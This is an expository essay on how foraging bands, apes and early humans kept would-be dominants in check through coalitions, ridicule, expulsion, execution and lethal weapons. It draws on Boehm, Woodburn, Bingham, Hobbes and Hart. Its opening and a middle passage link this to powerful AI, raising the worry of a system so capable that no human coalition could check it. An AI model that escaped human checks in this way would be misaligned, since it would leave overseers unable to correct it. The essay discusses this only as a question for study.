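# Rough parity, reverse dominance hierarchies and coalitionary enforcement: from human evolution to powerful AI

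## What dominance and equality mean in apes and in foraging bands

Mobile foragers live by hunting and gathering, move camp often and store little food. Many of the bands that anthropologists studied in the twentieth century had no chief, and nobody in them could order another adult about. This is puzzling, because chimpanzees and gorillas live in groups with a top-ranking male, and states have rulers. The anthropologist Bruce Knauft proposed in 1991 that political hierarchy in the human line followed a U-shaped course. It was steep among apelike ancestors, low through a long age of foraging, and steep again within the last several thousand years. *Fiercely Egalitarian* (Thomson, Lew-Levy and colleagues, 2025) compares four African foraging peoples and sets Knauft's proposal beside the work of critics who think that settled and stratified foragers were common long before farming.

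In an influential account by the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993), the members of a band jointly held down anyone who tried to rise above them. This account works only if the others together can defeat that individual. Strength is in *rough parity* when no individual can defeat every coalition that the others could form. An individual who can defeat them all *outmatches* the group. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) worry about the second case, in which a system is so capable that no coalition of people could check it.

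A *dominance hierarchy* is a ranking in which some individuals get priority over others by force or the threat of it, and the *alpha* is the individual at the top. A *coalition* is two or more individuals acting together against another in a conflict. According to *Whither dominance?* (Altschul 2024), a review of dominance in primates, primatologists speak of an *alliance* when the same partners, usually two, keep this up over a long time. *Levelling* is any act aimed at cutting down a would-be dominant, from ridicule to killing. Anthropologists have also used the word more loosely, for effects that nobody has to intend. Boehm listed older work that credited gambling, nomadic movement and accusations of witchcraft with levelling effects, and he thought that none of these could support a general theory.

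### Rank among chimpanzees, gorillas and bonobos

Rank in most primate groups comes from contests between two animals. The one with more fighting ability and motivation tends to win, and winning may raise a low-ranking animal or confirm a high-ranking one's place. Many fights are partly ritual, which spares the loser the worst harm. The hierarchy usually outlasts its members, because young animals keep entering it as old ones fall in rank or die. Altschul distinguishes rank from the personality trait of dominance, a lasting drive to reach high positions. A chimpanzee's drive stays fairly stable over its life while its rank rises and falls.

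Male chimpanzees enter the male hierarchy at about the age of twelve, climb, and then drop as they weaken with age. Females have a separate hierarchy, which they enter near the bottom, and they move up as older females die. In the wild, males come to dominate all the females even before reaching full size. In captivity, they do not always do so. *Female Affiliation and Status in Semi-Free-Ranging Chimpanzees* (2026) describes a sanctuary group in which the male hierarchy was steeper than the female one, as in the wild, but some females won fights against adult males and outranked them. The result was the same whether rank was measured by counting fights or by recording pant-grunts, the calls with which a chimpanzee formally signals submission.

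An alpha male chimpanzee benefits from his rank. He may, for example, lead his group to a concentrated patch of food that he can monopolise, even when the group as a whole would eat better at a scattered one. Other males sometimes band together to oust him, while some attach themselves to him and share in his standing. The alpha also depends on coalitions, and wild males who form more of them tend to rank higher. When an alpha loses his position, another male takes his place and the hierarchy continues.

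Gorilla groups vary in composition. In the usual description, a single silverback, a mature male, dominates several females. Observers have found a ranking among the females in some of these groups but not in others. Where several males live with females, researchers recorded a stable linear order among the males. In an all-male group, they found a clear alpha but no clear order beneath him.

Bonobos, the sister species of chimpanzees, show that joint action can overcome superior size. Males are larger on average, yet females often win conflicts with them. In *Drivers of female power in bonobos*, Surbeck, Cheng and colleagues (2025) compiled 30 yearly records from six wild communities in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, covering 1,786 conflicts between the sexes. Males gave way in 61% of conflicts on average, with yearly figures ranging from 18% in one community to 100% in another.

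The team tested three explanations for female power. The first is that winners tend to keep winning and losers to keep losing, which predicts more female power where males make up a larger share of the group. The second is that males gain less from aggression when several females appear fertile at once and no male can guard them all. The third is that females gain power by attacking males together. The data supported only the third. Females aimed 85% of their coalitions at males, and they won more conflicts in the communities and years in which they formed more coalitions.

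The evidence for this last link is limited to 15 yearly records in five communities, and in one of the two main versions of the statistical model the link fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059). It is also a correlation, and females who already have the upper hand may find it easier to gang up. Observers saw 57 joint attacks on males in two communities between 2016 and 2018, and at most two wounded the target. Some males stayed away from the community for days or weeks after an attack, so attacks that do little physical damage can still change behaviour.

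Bonobos have a dominance hierarchy and are not egalitarian, although coalitions of females change who ranks where. Females outranked about 70% of males on average, and a female held the top rank in just under half of the yearly records. In the rest, a male held it, often one whose mother lived in the community, since a male's standing depends heavily on his mother's.

### What was equal in an equal band

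Unlike in all three apes, nobody in the foraging bands at the centre of the debate held a recognised position of command. Thomson and colleagues studied 666 paragraphs of ethnography from 73 documents about four peoples: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Mbuti of the Congo rainforest, the San of southern Africa and the Okiek of Kenya and northern Tanzania. Most of the fieldwork dates from 1950 to 1985. The team coded each paragraph for practices that keep people equal and sorted the practices into six groups: moving camp, open access to resources, sharing, leadership without coercion, decision by consensus, and the enforcement of norms.

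Equality in these bands meant above all an equal say in political matters. Respected people gave advice, and others could ignore it. The !Xun, a San people, used their word for chief as a term of mockery. The Mbuti sent a spokesman to deal with neighbouring villagers, who could take him for a chief, but he had no authority at home and was often also the band's clown. Groups settled common matters by talking until they agreed. The Hadza often made no joint decisions, and each person went their own way. A person who disliked a domineering campmate could also leave, which was easy where nobody owned more than they could carry.

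Food was the other main thing that foraging bands equalized. They shared big game with the whole camp, while households kept more of their fruit, vegetables and small animals. Anthropologists call one common method *demand sharing*. People with little ask, often loudly, and the person with a surplus gives because refusal brings public denunciation or worse. Anyone could take materials for tools and weapons, so no one could make others dependent by controlling the supply. Successful hunters won respect, which created tension, and a !Xun hunter on a good run might stop hunting for a while to let other men have the attention.

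Equality between the sexes was less consistent. In all four peoples men and women did different work, and among the Hadza only initiated men received the most prized cuts of meat, though one ethnographer of a San people wrote that every adult in the band had the same rights. Altschul notes that males and females typically have separate hierarchies, so a rule that no man may rise above another does not make women or children equal to men. Differences in skill, reputation and luck remained everywhere.

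Not all foragers were equal even in this limited sense. The anthropologist James Woodburn distinguished *immediate-return* societies, which consume what they get within a short time, from *delayed-return* societies, which invest labour in assets that pay off later. The Hadza, Mbuti and San are closer to the immediate-return type. The Okiek are closer to the delayed-return type, since sons inherited beehives and livestock, and lineages held rights to the produce of particular land. Moving camp came up as a relevant practice in under 5% of the Okiek paragraphs, against 24% to 48% for the other three peoples. These percentages are a rough guide at best, because they measure what ethnographers chose to write about, and those for the Hadza and Okiek rest on only 33 and 43 paragraphs. In an earlier search covering foragers worldwide, Thomson and colleagues found hierarchy described more often than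 equality, though they suspected that their search terms had biased the sample.

Laws (2022), in the encyclopedia entry *Egalitarianism*, reports wide disagreement among anthropologists over what being equal means. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, propose studying the processes by which people maintain relative equality instead of treating equal outcomes as the defining mark of egalitarianism. They stress that people care about their own status, access to resources and autonomy. On this view, foragers need not be unusually selfless to resist a bully, because not wanting to be anyone's subordinate is reason enough. In a reply, *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou object that members of the same band differ in their ability to take part in these processes, depending on their position in several social categories at once.

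A strong reason to look at processes is that a band might lack a chief because nobody wants to be one or because others resist anyone who tries to become one, and the two cases look alike from outside until somebody tries. Woodburn held that foragers actively assert equality, and the ethnography of the Hadza, Mbuti and San supports him. People in all three groups formed coalitions, with a shared sense of being in the right, to put down those who behaved as superiors. Humans in general do seem to respect rank. Altschul cites an ethnographic study of 60 societies in which deference to superiors appeared as a virtue 133 times and never as a fault.

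### Hobbes and Hart on approximate equality

Philosophers wrote about rough parity long before anthropologists described such bands. In the classic statement, *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes wrote that people differ in strength, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others" who face the same danger. Secret machination, or plotting, does not need many people because it relies on surprise, while confederacy combines the strength of several people.

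Hobbes argued that this equality leads to conflict. People who are equally able have equal hopes of getting what they want, so they quarrel over it. Each also has reason to strike first and to go on subduing others until no power remains that could endanger him, so fear alone can make someone want to outmatch everyone. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign, a person or assembly to whom everybody hands over their strength. Chiefless bands are an awkward case for his argument because they had no sovereign and still lived together under rules that most members kept.

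Later in Leviathan, Hobbes argued that no fixed number of allies makes people safe. A group is large enough when its enemy can see that the odds do not favour an attack. When groups are small, one or two additions to either side can decide the outcome. He also argued that a multitude whose members each follow their own judgement offers no protection, because a very few people who agree among themselves can subdue it. Rough parity concerns only whether the possible coalitions could win, not whether one of them forms, and Hobbes saw that it might not.

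Three centuries later, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart took up the idea in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (Hart, 1961). He listed five plain facts about human beings that explain why every lasting legal system contains certain rules, such as limits on violence. He called one of them *approximate equality*. People differ in strength and still more in intellect, but no one is powerful enough to dominate the others for long without help. "Even the strongest must sleep at times", and while asleep he loses his advantage. Everyone therefore gains something from a system in which everyone shows restraint.

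Punishment depends on the same fact, because a legal system can coerce lawbreakers only while its supporters are stronger than they are. Hart argued that if some people were vastly stronger than the rest and did not need their restraint, sanctions would fail, and trying to impose them would be at least as dangerous as the conduct they were meant to stop. The weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get and live under their protection. He expected several strong men, each with his own followers, to live in an uneasy peace with one another. He gave relations between states, whose strengths differ enormously, as a real example, and wondered whether nuclear weapons would make their strengths more equal.

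Hart insisted that people might not have been approximately equal. He imagined some who were much stronger than the rest and better able to do without sleep. David Hume had raised the reverse case, of creatures too weak to resist. But Hart claimed only that no one could dominate the others "without co-operation". A ruler of ordinary strength can dominate a large population if enough people obey him willingly. Hart acknowledged that a master group can hold down a larger subject group if it has better means of coercion or more discipline, or if its victims cannot organise.

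Rough parity between individuals is therefore not enough to produce equality. Chimpanzees can join forces to bring down an alpha, yet they still have alphas, and kings ruled even though they could be killed in their sleep. Foraging bands must have had something else that kept anyone from staying on top. Whether the same thing could restrain an agent that outmatches everyone, such as a very powerful AI system, depends on what it was, and any answer is an inference from the human case. If the threat of being killed kept bands equal, equality should fail once no one can carry out that threat. If equality rested partly on people's freedom to leave, on the strong needing the co-operation of the weak, or on motives that no longer depended on fear, some of it might survive a loss of parity, provided that the stronger agent had the same needs or motives.

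## The view that followers jointly held down would-be leaders

Boehm argued that bands had no chiefs because followers deliberately prevented anyone from becoming one. When he published this explanation, most anthropologists attributed equality to circumstances, such as scattered game or changes in camp membership that left nobody with a steady following. Morton Fried, who helped to establish "egalitarian society" as a category in anthropology, stressed unintended levelling of this kind. Boehm (1993), in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, objected that equality appears in many social and ecological settings, including among gardeners and herders. These peoples shared small local communities and a strong dislike of bossiness. He argued that this dislike was a cause of equality and not just a reflection of it.

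Richard Lee lived with the !Kung of the Kalahari, a San people now usually called the Ju/'hoansi, and reported in 1979 that followers held back men who were gaining influence. One of the !Kung told him that they did have headmen, since "each of us is headman over himself". Woodburn, another fieldworker, argued in 1982 that foragers actively assert equality, and Boehm later extended the idea to small communities in general.

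### A hierarchy turned upside down

Boehm called an egalitarian community a *reverse dominance hierarchy*, meaning a group whose members jointly dominate anyone who tries to dominate them. In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, Boehm (1999) pictured an ordinary hierarchy as a pyramid with one or a few individuals on top, and an egalitarian band as the same pyramid upside down. In his account, members of the band still want to dominate others, as chimpanzees do, but they also hate being dominated. If they cannot count on dominating, they prefer that nobody does.

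An ape that faces a stronger rival alone usually submits out of fear. In Boehm's account, foragers felt the same fear, but a coalition of nearly the whole band made it safe for them to act on their anger. Knauft's U-shaped curve left a puzzle about how people could lose their hierarchical tendencies for so long and then regain them so quickly. Boehm answered that people never lost these tendencies, and that the same dispositions support despotism when a few people hold power and equality when many hold it jointly.

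Boehm added a third element, morality. Each band had an *ethos*, shared values about how people ought to behave, which made clear what counted as going too far. American Scientist's 2000 review of the book, *Hierarchy in the Forest*, describes the result as a "psychological tug of war" between the drive to dominate, resentment of domination, and moral codes that favour altruism.

The ethos mattered most for leaders, because bands wanted capable leaders but also feared them for their abilities. Foragers commonly expected a leader to be generous, even-tempered and modest. Among the Assiniboin of North America, the chief tended to be the poorest man in camp. Arapaho chiefs had to be strong towards whites and humble at home, and they hated having to be humble. The Arapaho report fits Boehm's theory better than an account of naturally modest chiefs would, because it describes men who wanted more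 authority than their followers would give them.

The equals in Boehm's account were the band's main political actors, in practice mostly adult men. When a visiting scientist doubted that the Ona, foragers of Tierra del Fuego, had no chiefs, an Ona man named Kankoat told him that they had many, since all the men were captains and all the women were sailors. The coalition usually left households alone, so a man could give orders to his wife and younger kinsmen.

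### How Boehm gathered his cases

Boehm began his survey in 1981 and went through material on hundreds of small societies. His 1993 article drew on 48 of them, some of them foragers and others settled or herding peoples. Few ethnographers had written much about the control of leaders, so he used any source that had something useful on the subject rather than a random sample. He also looked for small societies in which an individual held substantial authority.

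This method can show that a practice existed on several continents but not how common it was, because a society entered the survey only if somebody had described its politics well enough. A tally of how many of the 48 societies used ridicule or killing would partly reflect what ethnographers happened to notice. Boehm found the quality of the reports extremely uneven. Ethnographers often gave one sentence to a whole pattern of behaviour, and several hundred books and articles on foragers yielded only a few detailed accounts of an open political crisis.

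### From ridicule to expulsion

The mildest sanctions are ridicule and criticism. Lee recorded that among the !Kung, a man who had killed a large animal was supposed to sit down quietly, wait until someone asked, and answer that he had seen nothing much. Those who went to carry the meat home then complained loudly that he had dragged them out for a pile of bones. A well-known healer told Lee that a young man who kills much meat comes to think of himself as a chief and of others as his servants. The band belittled his meat to "cool his heart", since otherwise "someday his pride will make him kill somebody".

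The !Kung also weakened the link between hunting well and controlling meat. The owner of the first arrow to hit an animal got credit for the kill and had the duty of sharing it out. Because men often traded arrows, the owner might not have been on the hunt. Every successful hunter went through the same routine, whether or not he had shown any wish to give orders. Boehm took this as evidence that levelling is largely preventive.

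When a leader gives orders, followers can ignore them. Jean Briggs, an American anthropologist, lived in the 1960s with the Utku, a band of fewer than three dozen Inuit in northern Canada. Her adoptive father, Inuttiaq, led the band's Christian services and at one point tried to make the congregation stand up on command. People obeyed at first, but more and more ignored him until he gave up. Many Utku feared Inuttiaq, because they thought a man who never lost his temper could kill if he ever did, but they still stopped obeying him. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone threatened him.

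Briggs herself suffered the next sanction, ostracism. The Utku regarded any open anger as dangerous, and she cried, scolded, and once threw a knife into a pile of fish. She understood that a sermon preached to everybody on the evils of anger was meant as criticism of her. Later, when visiting sportsmen ruined one of the band's two canoes and wanted to borrow the other, Briggs protested angrily on the Utku's behalf. For about three months, people stayed polite but hardly visited her, and they relaxed only after a third party explained why she had objected.

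Boehm read the episode as political because Briggs had tried to speak for the whole band. Briggs read it as a response to her emotions, and the treatment of a woman named Niqi gives her reading some support. The Utku kept Niqi at a distance because of her temper and stinginess, although Boehm granted that she was not trying to control anybody. Bands used the same sanctions against many kinds of bad behaviour, so a report of ostracism or ridicule does not by itself show that the target was seeking power.

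Followers can also desert a leader. Among the Nambikwara of Brazil, whom Claude Lévi-Strauss visited in the 1930s, a chief's authority depended on families choosing to camp with him. Lévi-Strauss described how they left for another band if he demanded too much or could not find enough food.

In expulsion, by contrast, the band stays together and the offender leaves. Colin Turnbull described a near-expulsion among the Mbuti, who hunt by driving game into a line of nets. A man named Cephu secretly set his net in front of the others to catch the animals first. When the camp confronted him, he protested that he was an important man and a chief. Someone replied that the Mbuti had no chiefs, and that if he was one he should go and rule somewhere else. Cephu's few families could not have hunted well alone, so he apologised and gave up his meat.

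Expulsion is a serious threat even without violence. Boehm pointed out that many foragers could survive only by living in a band. A band could therefore put someone's life at risk just by refusing to cooperate with them.

### Killing, and one case in detail

Killing was the most severe sanction. Boehm's cases, which P2P Foundation's *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* reproduces from the 1993 article, differ in who did the killing and why. In parts of Arnhem Land in northern Australia, Aboriginal people eliminated aggressive men who tried to dominate them. The Iliaura, also in Australia, handed a quarrelsome man with a reputation for strong magic to a vengeance party from another people. Some Yaruro in South America killed a "chief" who had made his own deals with outsiders. Eskimo communities jointly killed men who murdered repeatedly, and the Netsilik executed a shaman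 who had begun to dominate them.

The Hadza case fits the theory least well. Woodburn argued that any Hadza man could kill another by stealth at little risk to himself, and that this kept men equal without anyone having to organise. Boehm left out cases in which the killers did not consciously single out aggressive people, such as killings of accused sorcerers among the Gebusi of New Guinea.

Killing is safest for the group when the victim has no one to avenge him. In societies with feuding clans, killing a man from another clan invites retaliation, but a man's own clan can kill him without starting a feud. In a band without feuds, the whole group can carry out the killing if the victim has no bodyguards.

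The best-documented execution comes from Lee's work among the !Kung. A man called /Twi had killed other people, and his neighbours decided he had to die. One man ambushed him near the camp and shot a poisoned arrow into his hip. They wrestled, and /Twi was winning when the attacker's mother-in-law seized him from behind and shouted to her son-in-law to run. /Twi went back to his hut, where some people tried to cut out the poison. He grabbed a spear and slashed a woman's face, then shot her husband in the back with a poisoned arrow.

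After that, nobody helped him. People took cover and shot at him until he was too weak to fight, and he had so many arrows in him that a witness compared him to a porcupine. After he died, men and women stabbed the body with spears. Lee understood this as a way of sharing responsibility, which left no single killer for /Twi's relatives to blame.

A lone attacker failed to kill /Twi even with surprise and poison, but the group succeeded. Killing him was still dangerous for the group, since he injured two people after the arrow hit him. Although he terrified his neighbours, they killed him because he had killed people. His case shows that a band could get rid of its most dangerous member, which Boehm's argument requires, but not that the !Kung would have done the same to a man who only wanted to be chief.

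### Who was killed, and how often

Lee collected accounts of 22 killings among the !Kung between 1920 and 1955, and put the rate at about 29 a year per 100,000 people, several times the rate in the United States today. All the killers were men, and so were most of the victims. Fights, often over adultery, led to many of the deaths, and revenge for those deaths led to more. Only a few of the 22 were executions of known killers by common consent. In a population of about 1,500, that rate means one killing every two or three years, so an anthropologist who stayed for a year or two could easily see none and conclude that the people were peaceful.

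Other collections of cases also show that most killings in bands were not political. Douglas Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events in 21 mobile foraging societies. In more than half, the killer acted alone. Almost two-thirds resulted from accidents, quarrels between families, executions within the group or personal motives such as rivalry over a woman.

Keith Otterbein compared capital punishment across a worldwide sample of societies and found it in nearly all of them, including small, uncentralised ones. Communities without rulers could evidently execute their members, but they did so for many offences besides seeking power.

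Knauft's study of the Gebusi shows why such deaths are hard to classify. Killings accounted for about a third of adult deaths, and most victims had been accused of sorcery. The accused might be someone who intimidates others or an unpopular person whom neighbours blame for an illness. The Gebusi also grow gardens, so findings about them may not apply to mobile foragers.

The same problem affects the count in Boehm's later book, *Moral Origins* (2012). He selected 50 foraging societies that he thought most resembled those of the late Ice Age, and found reports of execution in roughly half. The most frequent reason was intimidation through sorcery, and others included repeated murder, other forms of tyranny, and sexual offences such as incest. Most of the executions with a stated reason support Boehm if the sorcerers really were bullies, but the evidence is much weaker if many of them were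 scapegoats.

### Can rare killings explain everyday behaviour?

Even on Boehm's reading, executions of domineering people were rare, while modesty and sharing were daily habits. Boehm replied that a working deterrent should seldom be needed, because ambitious people know what the band will tolerate and usually stop in time, as Inuttiaq did. Anthropologists may also have missed some killings, since fieldwork is short, many of them spoke the language poorly, and some, he thought, had wanted to see harmony. These are fair points, and they make the shortage of killings compatible with the theory. But the shortage is not evidence for the theory, because a band whose members never thought about execution would also have few killings.

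Somewhat better evidence comes from bands in which outsiders had begun to suppress killing. When Lee started his fieldwork in 1963, eight years after the last killing on his list, the !Kung were still insulting hunters' meat. By the time Briggs lived with the Utku, missionaries and the Canadian police had arrived, but the band still ignored Inuttiaq's orders and shunned Briggs. Everyday levelling seems to have continued even when execution was unlikely. However, habits can outlast the threats that created them, and a few years is too short to rule this out.

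The !Kung healer said that the band mocked hunters because he worried that a proud hunter would kill someone. He did not say that hunters stayed modest for fear of being killed. Both fears may have been at work, but equality ultimately depended on the threat of execution only if hunters feared being killed. The more immediate threats were losing respect, company and a share of other people's meat, and these could have been enough to keep most people modest most of the time.

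### Did the band act as one?

David Erdal and Andrew Whiten accepted that foragers resist domination but thought the term "reverse dominance hierarchy" misleadingly described this as the group dominating its members. They proposed *counter-dominance* instead, in which each person resists attempts to dominate them by refusing orders, insisting on a share, or getting help from others if necessary. In a later chapter, summarised by the University of Washington's *Health and Income Equity*, they concluded from reports on foragers that the normal pattern was no hierarchy, together with sharing that went beyond kin and repayment. On their account, fewer attempts at domination succeeded as our ancestors became better at outmanoeuvring one another, and eventually trying was no longer worthwhile, so equality can result from many separate acts of resistance.

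Several of Boehm's own cases fit counter-dominance at least as well as his theory. Inuttiaq's congregation stopped obeying him one by one, and there is no sign that they had agreed to do so. Hadza men could kill by stealth without allies. The families who left a Nambikwara chief acted for themselves. But individual resistance failed against /Twi, and the camp confronted Cephu together.

Boehm described the coalition loosely enough to include much of this. It is large, ad hoc and community-wide, and it watches individual behaviour and is ready to use force if necessary, but it need not meet or have a plan. This looseness makes his theory easier to defend, but it also narrows his disagreement with Erdal and Whiten to the serious cases. One person can refuse an order or walk away from a bully who is not especially dangerous. But when a violent man is stronger than any of his neighbours, some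 of them have to act together, and each must trust the others to join in.

### What would count against Boehm

Boehm said his claim that followers reliably keep control would fail if researchers found many cases in which someone seeking dominance had turned a reverse dominance hierarchy back into an ordinary one. In his survey, he looked for such takeovers as well as for sanctions, and he concluded that small nomadic bands were universally egalitarian in their values.

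Many societies did become hierarchical, including some settled foragers. Boehm did not count these against his theory, since he claimed only that followers stayed in control while bands remained mobile. This limit is reasonable, but it weakens the test. A band that settled and acquired a chief no longer counts just when it would have become a counterexample, and a band that stayed mobile may have escaped chiefs because its members could leave. Telling the two explanations apart would require cases where leaving was difficult but joint resistance was still possible, or the reverse. Boehm's main critics in 1993 included Susan Kent, Robert Dentan, Harold Barclay and Knauft. In his 1999 book he answered the wider doubts mainly by expanding the survey and describing more cases in detail. That strengthened his claim that foragers consciously resist domination, but the surviving cases cannot show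 how often a band needed a coalition to do so.

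## The view that weapons made everyone easy to kill

In his 1982 essay, Woodburn traced the Hadza's power to kill by stealth to their hunting weapons, which kill people as well as game, and to the fact that nobody can guard against an ambush. Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm (2019), in *Zoon politikon*, quote his remark that every man had this power, "however physically weak, cowardly, unskilled or socially inept". This implies that a band would need a coalition less often than Boehm supposed.

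Woodburn called this a powerful levelling mechanism. A man who hoards, boasts or gives orders makes enemies, and any one of them can ambush him on a path or kill him in his hut while he sleeps. Wealth, power and prestige become dangerous to anyone who cannot protect himself. Woodburn's would-be chief has to fear each of his neighbours separately, rather than the joint anger of the band as in Boehm's account. Lee recorded a similar idea among the !Kung in 1969. When an argument came close to blows, a man might say that none of them was big and none small, that they were all men who could fight, and that he was going to get his arrows.

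This idea could explain why chimpanzee hierarchies survive when a coalition brings down an alpha male. His replacement is also strong or has strong allies, so the others must form a new coalition to remove him. If every member of a group can kill every other, a new leader is as exposed as the one he replaced, and the top position is worth less. The idea also fits the fact that equality between the sexes was less consistent than equality among men, since Woodburn was describing weapons that men carried. But Boehm's coalition was also mostly male in practice, so this pattern does not favour either theory.

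Woodburn showed what Hadza men could do, but not how often fear of a neighbour's arrows stopped anyone from giving orders, which would be hard to observe. The anthropologist Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes, who also works with the Hadza, subtitled *Egalitarianism and democratized access to lethal weaponry* "a neglected approach" (Stibbard-Hawkes, 2020). In 2026, Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* quoted him on how people keep each other equal from day to day, often by arguing, demanding shares and insulting those who have too much. Weapons may still matter indirectly, because insulting a stronger man is safer when he knows that you could kill him.

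### Why killing from a distance is cheap

Woodburn focused on the lone killer, while Paul Bingham, a molecular biologist, focused on groups. In *Human uniqueness* (1999), he argued that coalitionary enforcement, meaning punishment by a coalition or the credible threat of it, was both necessary and sufficient for people to cooperate widely with non-relatives. In his account, this enforcement became possible when the first members of the genus *Homo* learned to throw and club with enough force and accuracy to kill one another from a distance, which no earlier animal could do reliably.

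Bingham's theory addresses the question of why anyone punishes cheats and bullies. Punishment benefits the whole group, but only the punisher risks injury, so each member would prefer to leave the job to someone else. If the risk is small enough, however, a member's own share of the benefit can outweigh it, and self-interest is enough to make people join in.

Distance lowers the risk to attackers. A large man can't use his reach and grip on someone twenty metres away until he has crossed that ground under attack. Distance also makes room for more attackers. In a fistfight, only a few people can get at one man at the same time, and they take all the blows, but a dozen can throw stones at him at once.

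Suppose ten hits disable a man, everyone throws at the same pace, and nobody misses. One attacker against one target is an even fight. Ten attackers disable the target in a single round, during which he can land only one hit. The extra attackers shorten the fight and spread the remaining danger among more people. The blog Wyclif's Dust connects Bingham's theory with Lanchester's square law, a mathematical rule about combat at a distance.

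Surprise lowers the risk further and can make a large group unnecessary. An archer in ambush may need only one shot, and the target may never learn who fired it, which protects the killer from both a fight and revenge. In a camp of a few dozen people, though, others would quickly suspect anyone known to have quarreled with the victim.

Okada and Bingham developed the argument about the risks of punishing in *Human uniqueness, self-interest, and social cooperation* (2008). They concluded that this kind of cooperation can evolve only under stringent conditions, which among land animals only humans seem to have met. In other species, often only the powerful can punish at little risk. Levy reviews the animal evidence in *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* (2022) and notes that high-ranking apes who break up fights may do so because they have the most to gain and the least to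 fear. But subordinates sometimes punish too. In some *Polistes* wasps, the main queen eats about a third of the eggs that lesser queens lay, and the lesser queens often attack her if she eats more.

With Joanne Souza, Bingham later extended the theory to the whole of history. According to New Books Network's *Death From a Distance and the Birth of a Humane Universe*, they trace the big jumps in the size of societies to humans' ability to suppress conflicts of interest by coercing others at little risk to themselves. The blog post *Throwing stones to kill from distance* (2018) gives a sympathetic account in which the threat of low-risk punishment deters cheats and free-riders. The mechanism is plausible, but Bingham goes too far in claiming that it is sufficient. All recent foragers, including settled ones with hereditary ranks, have had lethal hunting weapons, so weapons alone cannot produce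 equality.

### Fists, teeth and sleeping chimpanzees

Gintis, van Schaik and Boehm first made their case in *Zoon politikon* (2015), which combined weapons with a second condition, *interdependence*. Early humans needed one another to drive predators off carcasses, hunt, raise children and get through illness, so they had a strong interest in fair sharing. Lethal weapons let them punish anyone who took more by force, which kept bullies from ruling. Physical strength lost much of its political value, but because people depended on one another, groups still wanted leaders and came to follow those who could persuade.

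Gintis and colleagues use chimpanzees to show what happens without weapons. A male attacked in his sleep wakes up and fights, and the surprise does him little harm. Wrangham described several cases in which three or four males attacked another for twenty minutes without killing him. Chimpanzees brandish branches and throw rocks in displays, but they rarely hit their target, and Gintis and colleagues know of no case in which a non-human primate used a weapon to injure or kill a member of its own species.

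Richard Wrangham, the primatologist whose cases these are, points out in *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) that such attacks often succeed. Groups of chimpanzees, lions, wolves or spotted hyenas can kill adults of their own species at very little risk to themselves. People can also execute someone without hunting weapons, for example by drowning him or pushing him off a cliff. These facts count against the idea that groups need weapons to kill at little risk. They count much less against Woodburn, because a lone archer can safely kill someone stronger, which a lone chimpanzee cannot do. Weapons therefore make the most difference when the attackers are few, or when the victim would see a crowd coming.

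Gintis and colleagues say their proposal would be in trouble if researchers found a primate society with several adult males and females that had no weapons and no dominance hierarchy, but whose members still suppressed would-be dominants. The best candidate is the muriqui, a Brazilian monkey whose males live together with little sign of rank. Gintis and colleagues answer that male muriquis hardly compete for mates, because females ovulate unpredictably and no male can monopolise them, so there is little domination to resist. Bonobo females do resist males jointly, but bonobos still have ranks.

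Looking for a counterexample is a fair test, but failing to find one does not show that weapons were the cause. Humans also differ from other primates in having language, cooking their food and getting much more help raising children. The comparison cannot separate the effect of weapons from the effects of everything else unique to humans, because it includes only one species with weapons.

### How old the weapons are

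If weapons made everyone easy to kill, when that happened depends on which weapons it took. Bingham's account requires only stones and clubs, so the change could have come about two million years ago. Gintis and colleagues also rely on wooden spears. Much of the argument draws on the Hadza and !Kung, who had bows and poisoned arrows, for which the evidence is far more recent.

The evidence for stones as weapons is indirect. Roach and colleagues found that *Homo erectus* already had a body suited to accurate overhead throwing. At Olduvai in Tanzania, Mary Leakey excavated concentrations of stones, some carefully rounded, and Barbara Isaac judged their size and shape right for throwing. Isaac also collected reports of foragers stoning early European intruders, sometimes causing serious casualties faster than muskets did. These reports show that practised throwers can kill with stones, but not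 that the early people of Olduvai used stones on one another. Other researchers have doubted that they used them even to scare off predators.

The best early spears come from Schöningen in Germany, where Hartmut Thieme reported several wooden ones in 1997. They lay near the butchered remains of more than a dozen horses, and their balance suited them for throwing. Gintis and colleagues call them the first unambiguously lethal weapons in the archaeological record. Wrangham gives their age as at least 400,000 years, but some archaeologists think they are considerably younger. Wood rarely survives that long, so the first spears were probably older than any yet found.

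Stone tips and long-range weapons left more traces. Gintis and colleagues cite a stone point lodged in the backbone of a wild ass. They say people in Africa could have used darts or arrows for at least 50,000 years, and that bows may go back about 60,000. Wrangham puts the first arrows at 60,000 to 70,000 years ago. Gintis and colleagues say researchers have only begun to study the prehistory of arrow poison. Poison makes even a shallow wound dangerous, which gives a weak or clumsy man a much better chance. But it may take hours to work, which leaves the victim time to fight back.

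Evidence of weapons being used on people is later still. It includes a child from 27,000 to 36,000 years ago, found at Grimaldi on the Italian coast with a point in its spine, and a Nubian cemetery from 12,000 to 14,000 years ago in which 40% of the dead had weapon injuries. A painting in Spain's Remigia cave, probably from the early Neolithic, shows ten men holding up bows beside a man on the ground with ten arrows in him. Gintis and colleagues suggest it may depict a group execution, but add that it could equally be a revenge raid. The skeletons are ambiguous in the same way, because we can't tell from an arrow wound whether the archer was a neighbour or an enemy from elsewhere.

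### Wrangham's objection from timing

Wrangham believes that human evolution reduced *reactive aggression*, hot-tempered attack in response to a threat or frustration. He calls this *self-domestication*, because the change resembles what happened to domestic animals but no other species did the selecting. The earliest signs are in fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, about 315,000 years old, which have shorter faces, smaller teeth and less prominent brows than earlier humans had. If weapons caused the change, they should have improved at about that time or just before.

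*Targeted conspiratorial killing, human self-domestication and the evolution of groupishness* (Wrangham, 2021) argues that no such improvement in weapons is known. Spears were already sophisticated 400,000 years ago, and arrows did not appear until more than 200,000 years after the Jebel Irhoud fossils. Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* apparently had lethal weapons too, but they do not show the same signs of domestication. Wrangham accepts that weapons would have made killing a bully easier, but denies that they explain why only our species changed. He attributes the change to the ability to plan a killing in words.

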